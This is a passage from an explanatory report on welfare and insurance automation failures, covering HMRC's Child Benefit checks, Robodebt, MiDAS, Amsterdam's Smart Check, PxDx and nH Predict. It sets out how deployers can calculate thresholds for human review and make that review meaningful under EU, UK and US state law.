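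An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these changes. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing did not know about the changes. Its remit covered the data sharing, not what HMRC did with the results.

Other faults had been there since the pilot. The Home Office matched only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew out of the UK, flew back to Dublin and drove home across the land border. The Detail found other families whom HMRC had flagged for trips they never took, including one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

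The table uses the National Audit Office's figures, which were correct in April 2026.

| | 2024 pilot | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of travel data | 12 months | Five years |
| Payroll check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
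| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The fall from 54% to 38% compares all the matches that HMRC investigated. Among families whose payments stopped, the fall was steeper, from 61% to 38%, because the payroll check in the pilot had cleared some families before their payments stopped. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, writes that more than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended. That is true but understates the total, because it leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared after their payments had stopped.

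The missing check explains only part of the fall. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 people at the start, about 49% of the remaining cases would have been ineligible, still well below the pilot's 61%. The longer look-back may account for some of the rest. HMRC's explanation is that, once problems emerged, it let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. That probably lowered the standard of proof, so the pilot and rollout did not measure eligibility in quite the same way.

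### What suspending first was worth

HMRC suspended payments before asking the family any questions. It told the National Audit Office that staff made each decision to suspend and that none were automated. But without the payroll check, staff had little information that could have contradicted the travel record.

Most of the scheme's savings did not depend on suspending payments before asking claimants. If HMRC had kept paying for one month while it waited for an answer, it would have paid each ineligible claimant about £117, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child. For 9,300 ineligible claimants, the total is about £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if each had two children. That is about 2% to 3% of the £60 million HMRC says the first rollout saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money later.

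However, about 14,000 eligible families temporarily lost their payments. HMRC had finished 76% of these families' enquiries by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Before the rollout, it had described the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden". That description doesn't fit a family that has to fill in a form while its payments are stopped. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

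### Why the reported error rate fell from 71% to about 60%

In January 2026, Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the claimants (71%) as eligible by the end of December. Another 1,109 were ineligible, and about 5,600 cases were still open. Marks expected the ineligible share to settle between 30% and 50%. That range was inconsistent with the case counts, because the share would have been only 28% even if every open case had turned out to be ineligible.

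HMRC corrected the figures in March because it had wrongly included cases that it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's letter to the committee. The corrected count was 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible, with about 500 cases open. By 27 July, the totals were about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible (39%), according to a later letter from Marks (2026). The 71% figure is therefore out of date, although about 60% of the suspensions still fell on eligible families.

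The same letter shows that an early count can mislead. At the end of December, 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by the end of February the figure was 41%. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC generally took longer to confirm that a claim was ineligible. A pilot's results from its first few months of closed cases therefore depend on which cases close first. Between March and July, the ineligible total fell by about 300 as HMRC reconsidered cases at claimants' request.

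### HMRC's case for the scheme, and the second rollout

HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to Child Benefit fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit. Unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. HMRC could have asked all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, but it argued that questioning the fewer than 1% with a suspicious travel record would be less of a burden overall. Based on the pilot, it projected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

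The case for using travel data is strong. HMRC used it to find more than 9,000 people who were receiving money they were not entitled to, and the National Audit Office urged HMRC not to let the experience deter it from trying new methods. But HMRC saved less in the first year than the £128 million it had expected, and Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the roughly £350 million in the 2024 Budget.

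HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process. Staff check payroll records before they contact anyone, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, then another month before it makes a final decision. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four and can send it online.

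HMRC also began slowly, with 50 new cases a week. A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they understood the letters. This amounted to the second pilot HMRC had skipped in 2025.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. That is better than 39%, but only 16% of the new enquiries had closed. In the first rollout, most ineligible cases closed late, so the final figure could be higher. It could also be lower if HMRC reverses some decisions on reconsideration.

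To make up for the lower savings, HMRC is considering a longer look-back period for identifying people who may have left. Marks promises safeguards, including one against questioning people about absences that predate their claim. But a longer look-back period was one of the changes HMRC failed to test in 2025, so it should run a small pilot before using one again.

### Robodebt used accurate data to answer the wrong question

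Australia's Robodebt scheme would have failed the first test. It relied on the tax office's annual income figures, but benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which even an accurate annual total does not show.

In the earlier example, averaging wrongly attributed earnings of A$1,000 to the worker in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. Based on the averaged earnings, the worker was overpaid A$400 a fortnight and owes A$5,200, when the true debt is zero.

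A second source, such as payslips or bank statements, would have exposed the mistake by showing no wages in those 13 fortnights. Before Robodebt, officers could get pay records from employers when checking for a debt. Under the new scheme, recipients had to get the records themselves. Many no longer had payslips from years earlier, or had worked for firms that had since closed. The department treated missing evidence as support for its own figure, although it had never established the debt.

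The Royal Commission into the scheme rejected that reasoning in its July 2023 report. In a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, it wrote that "the notion that averaging without more could prove a debt was unsound". It was even more critical of the penalties. To charge a penalty, the department needed strong evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. Some internal legal advice seems to have assumed this whenever averaging produced a debt.

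In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in draft advice, but the department never had the advice finalised. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, also ruled against averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department could have treated those rulings as tests of the method, but it kept using averaging on everyone else.

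Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful the same month. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

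Robodebt's income averaging had no lawful basis, even in cases where the average was close to the truth. A larger pilot would not have fixed this, because a pilot only measures how often a method is right. Lawyers therefore need to confirm that the evidence can legally support the action before anyone measures its precision.

### MiDAS treated a mismatch as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013, compared claimants' reports with their employers' and opened a fraud case when the two did not match. It could also spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, which made someone who had worked for only part of the quarter appear to have hidden income. Robodebt later made the same mistake by spreading income evenly over fortnights.

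The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information but did not explain why the agency suspected them. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefit ended. If a claimant did not answer within about ten days, or chose an answer that counted against them, the system made a finding of fraud without staff review. The claimant then owed the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest.

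A mismatch can be good evidence that a payment was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of fraud, which requires intent. An employer may have entered the wrong dates, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question about severance pay. An unanswered message is even weaker evidence of intent, particularly when the agency cannot tell whether anyone opened it.

The agency eventually reviewed its own findings, starting with 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, and found that 93% of those did not involve fraud. A wider review, completed in 2017, reversed about 34,000 (85%) of the 40,195 fully automated findings it covered. It also covered 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong.

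These figures count false findings of fraud. Some of the people may still have received too much benefit through an honest mistake, so the share who owed nothing was probably lower. The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that staff prevented some errors, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. Almost half the findings were still wrong when staff were involved, so human involvement cannot replace better evidence.

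The agency could have learned most of this before launch. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample of 100 cases will contain only about 15 correct findings, which is clear evidence that the system doesn't work.

### When one group bears more of the errors

HMRC's results for Northern Ireland show why a single overall figure is not enough. Of 826 people HMRC investigated there in the first rollout, 744 were eligible and 82 were not, so precision was about 10%, compared with about 40% for everyone else.

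The pilot probably included enough cases from Northern Ireland to reveal the problem to anyone who looked at them separately. Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director general, told the Treasury Committee that there were probably only about 140, which may have been too few. But if they resembled the later cases, only about 14 would have been ineligible, compared with about 76 at the pilot's overall rate of 54%. That gap is too large to be due to chance.

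Amsterdam did look at groups separately. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, and hoped it would be fairer than letting caseworkers choose. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* published an investigation of it in June 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, gender or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

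In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Removing nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can be linked to it. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap almost disappeared in the test data.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications over three months. The correction had removed one bias in the old data, but in live use the model showed a different one, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. One possible reason is that the training data covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who may differ from applicants in general. Some of the gap could also be chance, since a three-month pilot produces few wrong flags in each group.

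The model would also have sent more applicants for investigation than caseworkers did, and it was no better at finding the applications with real problems. The evidence supported the city's decision to end the project in November 2023, although this returned the choice of whom to investigate to caseworkers, whose errors may be uneven too.

Some measures of fairness conflict, so better data would not have solved every problem. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 20% of applications in group A and 10% in group B contain an error. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications.

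| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Correct applications | 800 | 900 |
| Errors flagged (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Correct applications flagged (10%) | 80 | 90 |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |

More than half the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a third in group A, despite what seems a fair rule that a correct application is equally likely to be flagged in either group.

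The city could try to raise group B's precision to 67%. If the software still caught 80 errors there, it could wrongly flag at most 40 people, or 4.4% of that group's correct applications. People in group A who made no mistake would then be more than twice as likely to face an investigation as those in group B.

There is one way to make both measures equal, which is to catch a smaller share of the errors in one group. If the software caught only 71 of group A's 200 errors and still wrongly flagged 80 people, both groups would have a precision of 47% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The city would then find 36% of the errors in group A and 80% in group B, which is hard to defend as equal treatment.

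The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

false-positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × share caught

If software has the same precision for two groups and catches the same share of incorrect applications in each, but the groups have different base rates, its false-positive rates for them must differ. The exception is when the software never flags a correct application, so both false-positive rates are zero.

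A deployer therefore has to choose which measure matters most for the action it plans to take. If a flag stops someone's money, that measure is the false-positive rate, which is the chance that an eligible person will lose income. Precision matters more when staff will read the flag as a sign of guilt, because it measures how often they would be right.

Before making that choice, the deployer should check whether the gap comes from bad data. In Northern Ireland, HMRC's travel data were missing journeys home through Dublin, and it could remove those cases without treating anyone else worse. The deployer should also check the base rates. If caseworkers investigated one group more often in the past, they will have found more errors there, and the group may look riskier than it is. Investigating a random sample from each group would show how much of the difference is real.

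## Setting the threshold for human approval

Testing tells a deployer how often a system's recommendations are wrong. The deployer then has to decide which ones a person must approve before they take effect. The dividing line is the sign-off threshold, and a deployer can calculate it by comparing the cost of a review with the harm the review prevents. The calculation needs six quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
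- **L** is the loss if the deployer acts on a wrong recommendation.
- **d** is the reviewer's catch rate, the chance that they stop a wrong recommendation.
- **f** is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one.
- **G** is the cost of overturning a right one, such as a payment to someone who is not entitled to it.
- **c** is the cost of a review, including staff time and any harm from the delay.

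Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the deployer pays c, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − d)L, and mistaken overturns cost (1 − p)fG. Review pays when those three costs add up to less than pL, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (c + fG) ÷ (dL + fG)

Suppose a review costs £15 and a wrong refusal costs £1,200. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong refusals but also overturns 5% of correct ones, which costs £300 each time. Review then saves money on average when the chance that a refusal is wrong exceeds £30 ÷ £735, or about 4%. A person should check any refusal above that threshold, and the software can issue the rest.

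### A poor reviewer makes review look pointless

If the reviewer catches only 10% of wrong refusals, the threshold rises to £30 ÷ £135, or about 22%. Taken at face value, this means the software can act alone on a refusal with a 20% chance of being wrong, even though the refusals are as risky as before and only the reviewer has got worse. If the catch rate falls below c ÷ L, which is 1.25% here, the threshold exceeds 100% and no refusal would be sent for review under the formula.

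The formula compares only two options, reviewing a recommendation and letting it through. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong, and an officer working without the software would cost £50 a case and make a wrong £1,200 refusal in 4% of cases.

| Arrangement | Cost of staff time | Cost of errors | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and a reviewer who catches 60% | £15 | £61.50 | £76.50 |
| Officer without software | £50 | £48 | £98 |
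| Software alone | £0 | £120 | £120 |
| Software and a reviewer who catches 10% | £15 | £121.50 | £136.50 |

A deployer with the weaker reviewer would save £16.50 a case by dropping the review, £38.50 by dropping the software, and £60 by improving the reviewer.

Low catch rates are a realistic worry, as the wrong fraud findings that got past Michigan's staff suggest.

### Whose loss to count

The threshold depends heavily on L, which the deployer chooses. The other figures in this table are the same as in the first example.

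| What the deployer counts | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cost of handling a complaint | £100 | 40% |
| That cost and the money the person loses | £1,200 | 4% |
| Both, and the cost of losing a home over unpaid rent | £5,000 | 1% |

A deployer that counts only its own costs would let the software issue refusals with a 39% chance of being wrong. Those costs can be very small. By April 2026, HMRC had paid compensation averaging about 23p per eligible family whose Child Benefit it had stopped.

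Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the idea to software that acts for an organisation and harms people who had no say in assigning its task. The usual remedies are liability, which makes the organisation pay afterwards, and regulation, which restricts what it may do beforehand. Until one of these applies, it is up to the organisation to count the affected person's loss when it sets the approval threshold.

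The deployer should count G in full too. If a reviewer wrongly lifts a block on a fraudulent payment, the customer might lose £3,000. With G at £3,000 and L at £1,200, the threshold is about 19%, because the reviewer's mistakes now cost more.

### Checking whether a stated 4% means 4%

The formula also needs a reliable value for p. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 4% of the recommendations given a 4% chance of error are wrong.

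To check whether the stated chances of error are accurate, staff sort recommendations into bands by that figure, draw a random sample from each band and investigate those cases fully. In a sample of 500 recommendations marked 4%, about 20 should be wrong, though chance alone could produce anything from 12 to 29. If 60 are wrong, the true rate is about 12%, and the deployer should use that figure for the whole band until the developer corrects the score.

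Reviewers' everyday verdicts are not good enough for this test. Suppose the software's estimated error rate is 10%, and the estimate is correct. Reviewers who catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and overturn 5% of the right ones will overturn 10.5% in total. That total is close to the software's estimate, but more than four in ten of the overturns are mistakes.

Systems built on language models often don't provide a natural probability that an answer is correct. One substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) had two small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Treating full agreement as no risk would therefore have let through answers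 that were wrong 21% or 32% of the time.

On a set of school maths problems, the smaller model's agreement score was close to its accuracy. But a score that works well on one kind of case may be almost useless on another, so a deployer has to test calibration on its own cases. Larger models need the same test, although they make fewer mistakes.

### When there is no usable probability

A data match or a fixed rule usually gives no probability. In that case, the deployer can use the error rate from its pilot as p for every case. If 24 of the 400 matches in the pilot were wrong, p is 6%. That is above a 4% threshold, so a person should review every match.

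Splitting the category may save reviewers work. For example, a second source might agree with the match in 300 of the 400 cases, with 3 of those matches wrong, and disagree or be missing in the other 100, with 21 wrong. The error rates would be 1% and 21%, so reviewers could concentrate on the second group. Even allowing for chance in the sample, the rate in the first group would probably be below 3%.

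A person should approve every recommendation until someone has measured the error rate. Otherwise, a deployer could avoid review by not measuring errors.

### 10,000 recommendations and 420 reviews

Suppose a system produces 10,000 recommendations a week and the deployer has seven reviewers, each able to check 12 a day. Together they can check 420 in a five-day week, or about 4% of the total. If 1,500 recommendations are above the threshold, 1,080 of them will not get the review they need.

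Reviewers should start with the cases where a review has the greatest net benefit, p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·G − c. These are often not the cases where the recommendation is most likely to be wrong.

| Recommendation | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a penalty fee | 30% | £200 | £10.50 |
| Refuse a claim | 10% | £1,200 | £43.50 |
| Close an account | 5% | £5,000 | £120.75 |

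The account closure should be reviewed first, even though it is the least likely to be wrong. If some reviews take much longer than others, the deployer should rank cases by benefit per hour of review. It should also reserve a few reviews for cases chosen at random from those that would otherwise go unreviewed. Twenty a week would produce a sample of 500 in about six months.

The deployer must then decide what to do with the other 1,080. If 8% of them are wrong and each error costs £1,200, letting them all through would cost about £104,000 a week. Reviewing them would prevent about £62,000 of that. The reviews would cost £16,200 and mistaken overturns about £15,000, leaving a net gain of about £31,000 a week. On these figures, the deployer should hire 18 more reviewers.

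Until then, the deployer can slow the system down, since it chose the rate of 10,000 cases a week. At 2,800 a week, about 420 would be above the threshold, and reviewers could check all of them. HMRC took a similar approach when it slowly restarted its Child Benefit checks.

Slowing down lets some wrong payments continue for longer. This does little harm when an agency is collecting a debt from five years ago, but a lot when a thief is emptying an account. A deployer that cannot wait needs more reviewers, or an automatic action that it can quickly undo.

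Asking the same seven people to work faster would lower the catch rate. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends a maximum workload for each shift. It also advises against launching a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. If 60% of a system's recommendations are above the threshold, the deployer should fix the system before hiring more people to correct its output.

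### Systems that learn when to ask for help

Researchers have tried to automate the choice of which cases to send to a person, an approach called "learning to defer". In most of this work, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), one model works with one human, and the system learns its rule from past cases before it goes live. Staffing limits have received less attention. Saketos and colleagues note that a 2025 method by Lykouris and Weng controls how many cases go to human reviewers, but is measured against an ideal policy that assumes immediate review.

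Saketos and colleagues include the queue for expert review in the calculation. In their simulations, questions arrive one at a time, and the system either issues the model's answer or sends the question to an expert. The researchers set the penalty at 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each question waiting in the queue. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round.

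Their experts never make mistakes, so d is 1, f is 0, and the threshold formula reduces to c ÷ L, or 25%. The penalty for waiting raises the threshold. Under their formula, a question with less than about a 31% chance of error is never worth sending to an expert, even when the queue is empty, and the threshold rises further as the queue grows.

The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each level of agreement, and it gets data only from questions the experts have finished. It gets no feedback on answers it issues itself. If a few early results make one level look safe, the system may stop sending those questions to the experts, and its answers could then often be wrong without the system detecting it. The researchers avoid this by having the system assume the worst about each level until it has enough evidence.

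The researchers measured each method's extra loss compared with an ideal policy that knew the model's true accuracy from the start. A cautious learning method did best on all six combinations of model and question set. On the medical questions, a version that took the agreement scores at face value had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss. On the maths questions, where the scores were more informative, that version generally did about as well as the researchers' standard learning method.

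These results support checking scores against investigated cases and treating an untested kind of case as risky. They are weaker evidence of how much money a deployer would save, because the questions had known answers and real reviewers make mistakes. The simulated system also has to issue the model's answer when the queue is full, whereas a benefits agency can keep paying until a reviewer is free. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further risks with such systems, including too much reliance on imperfect experts and error rates that differ between groups.

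### Simpler kinds of threshold

Many organisations will prefer a rule that staff can apply without estimating a probability for each case, such as requiring a person to approve anything above a fixed sum. The formula can help to set this limit. With the earlier figures, review is worth its cost above about £475 if 10% of recommendations are wrong, and above about £2,475 if 2% are. A limit that suited an accurate system will therefore be too high if the system gets worse. A fixed sum also does not reflect how much money the customer has in reserve.

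A money limit also fails if the software splits a large amount into small ones, whether by design or by accident. With a limit of £1,000, a system could charge one customer £95 twelve times, or £1,140 in total, without anyone's approval. A cumulative limit for each person prevents this, and a daily limit for the whole system helps contain a repeated fault. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that misread a supplier's page and placed forty orders before anyone looked, which a limit on each order would not have stopped.

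Another option is to let software approve requests but require human approval for every refusal, payment stop or accusation. This suits cases where a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong approval. It can still require a lot of staff. If a system makes 10,000 recommendations a week and 8% are refusals, people must review 800 a week. The rule also has to cover delays and partial refusals, or the system could leave a request pending for months without triggering a review.

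The most serious decisions may need more than one approver. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that at least two people independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. It also advises documenting how to settle disagreements between these reviewers.

If each reviewer catches 60% of errors and either can block a recommendation, together they catch 84%. They also overturn almost 10% of correct recommendations, compared with 5% for a single reviewer. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, about 4.5% of those the first reviewer approves will be wrong. That is just above the 4% threshold for a loss of £1,200, so a second review is barely worth its cost. For a loss of £20,000, the threshold is 0.25% and the second review is easily worth it.

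The 84% catch rate holds only if the two people miss errors independently. If both rely on the same faulty record, or the second trusts the first one's signature, the rate may stay close to 60%.

### Laws that let only a clinician deny a claim

Several US states require by law that a person approve each health insurance denial. These laws mainly cover denials based on medical necessity, where the insurer says the patient does not need the treatment.

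The table draws on three statutes: California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) and Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025). The other entries are based on the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), and California's start date comes from Cohen Healthcare Law Group's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*.

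| State | Start date | Rule for denials based on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a competent clinician decides |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Algorithms may approve requests, but only a clinician may deny one |
| Arizona | 1 July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |
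| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make any denial |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | No denial until a clinical peer has taken part in a review |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Whoever denies the request must use independent medical judgement |

The first four were in force by December 2026. Other states have similar laws. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in its overview *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make these denials. The American Medical Association reports that Nebraska bars AI from being the sole basis for a denial and that Texas bars automated systems from making one "wholly or partly".

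Those two wordings could lead to different results. Suppose software recommends a denial and a doctor approves it after ten seconds. The insurer could argue that AI was not the "sole basis", because a doctor took part. That argument is harder in Texas, where the system may not make even part of the decision. In Arizona the medical director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, which rules out just approving what the software proposes. But Arizona's statute sets no minimum review time and gives regulators no test for whether the director used independent judgement.

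Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The law also allows other licensed health professionals to deny requests. The threshold formula gives another reason to treat approvals and denials differently. Insurers have a strong incentive to look for wrong approvals because these cost them money, but a wrong denial mainly harms the patient, who may give up without appealing.

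The state laws leave large gaps. KFF explains that most workers with employer insurance are in plans their employers fund themselves, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. The laws also may not cover denials on administrative grounds, such as when the insurer says the policy excludes a treatment. Congress could also override state rules on AI, as the Trump administration has proposed.

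Federal rules fill some of the gaps. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a health professional with suitable expertise has had to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, since January 2024. General duties can also apply to employer plans. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each one. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients.

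### When a flat rule beats a calculated one

A flat rule such as "a clinician makes every denial" will sometimes require paying for reviews that do little good. In the earlier example, there are 800 refusals a week and each error causes a £1,200 loss. If only 2% of the refusals are wrong, reviewing them all costs about £12,000 a week more than the harm it prevents. If 10% are wrong, reviewing them all saves about £35,000 a week after costs. A deployer that is unsure which error rate is right should review them all if it thinks the chance of the 10% rate is more than about one in four.

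A flat rule is therefore better when nobody has good evidence for the value of p, as with a new system or a rare kind of case. It is also better when L is hard to quantify, as with a missed cancer treatment or an accusation of fraud.

A deployer that wants fewer reviews can choose a low L or an optimistic p, and an outsider would have to examine every estimate to prove the deployer wrong. A regulator can check a flat rule by sampling denials and looking for the name of the person who made each one. A name shows only that someone signed, so the regulator still has to find out whether that person reviewed the case.

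The calculated threshold works best for large numbers of small, reversible decisions with well-tested error rates, such as late fees that the deployer can refund the same day. Most deployers will need both a flat rule to set the minimum for severe outcomes and the formula to pick out additional cases for review. Where the law requires a person to decide, as California does for medical denials, the deployer has to pay for the reviews even if the formula puts their cost above their benefit.

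## Making the reviewer able to change the outcome

A sign-off threshold determines which recommendations go to a reviewer, but it protects people only if the reviewer rejects the incorrect ones. If the reviewer approves everything, the affected person is no safer than if the software had acted alone.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under European data protection law, a reviewer's signature does not by itself make a decision human. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018. Under those guidelines, a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and a person who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision,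 and should consider all the relevant data. UK law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement", which the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains must be active rather than token.

The AEPD suggests checking whether reviewers can alter the result, have the training to judge it, are free from pressure to agree, and have the information, tools and time they need. A prison officer who handles a parole file fails the first check because the officer can't change the predicted risk of reoffending or the judge's decision. A reviewer who has to check 100 hundred-page reports a day doesn't have enough time, since that means reading about 21 pages a minute for eight hours.

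Deployers' own accounts of their reviews are weak evidence that the reviews work. According to the ICO, 84% of UK organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, and only 2% report no oversight. But when the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software, it found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, as the law firm A&O Shearman reports in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The two groups differ, so the findings don't contradict each other. Still, an employer can sincerely believe it checks outputs when the checks achieve little.

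### Why reviewers approve mistakes

One reason reviewers fail to correct a system's recommendations is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own knowledge or observations. Working conditions can make this bias worse, or lead a reviewer who doesn't trust the system at all to accept its output anyway.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), adds that a handbook told advisers the system recorded every change. One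 adviser recalled a trainer warning staff that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves, whereas advisers who accepted a wrong category faced no such questions.

Targets can have a similar effect. The EDPS writes that under Robodebt, many employees processed debt notices without a proper review because internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

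Some reviewers lack the information that would reveal a mistake, as HMRC's staff did when they suspended Child Benefit without first checking payroll records. The screen can also steer a reviewer towards accepting the recommendation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red risk score may suggest guilt, and that someone who first sees a person labelled a "potential fraudster" will judge the rest of the file with that label in mind.

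### PxDx and nH Predict

The best-known example of hurried approval comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. Its PxDx software flags claims for denial when the test or procedure isn't one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

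At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas one minute each would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody is refused care because the review takes place after treatment. Even if no patient goes untreated, a patient can still receive the bill. A mismatch between codes may be a fair reason to ask the patient's doctor for more information, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a medical judgement about a patient.

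UnitedHealth's nH Predict software predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients with Medicare Advantage plans sued the insurer in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors' judgement and cut off care, and that it pressured staff to follow the predictions by disciplining those who departed from them. They also allege an error rate of about 90%, based on how often patients won on appeal. That figure does not show how many of all the denials were wrong, because few patients appeal and those who do may have stronger cases.

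UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, that it does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. In that ruling the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

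A tool officially described as a guide can still determine outcomes if employees are punished for ignoring it. Disciplinary records and the share of stays that ended on the predicted day would be better evidence of its influence than the official description.

### How a recommendation changes the standard of evidence

Experiments can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effects of workload and pressure. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

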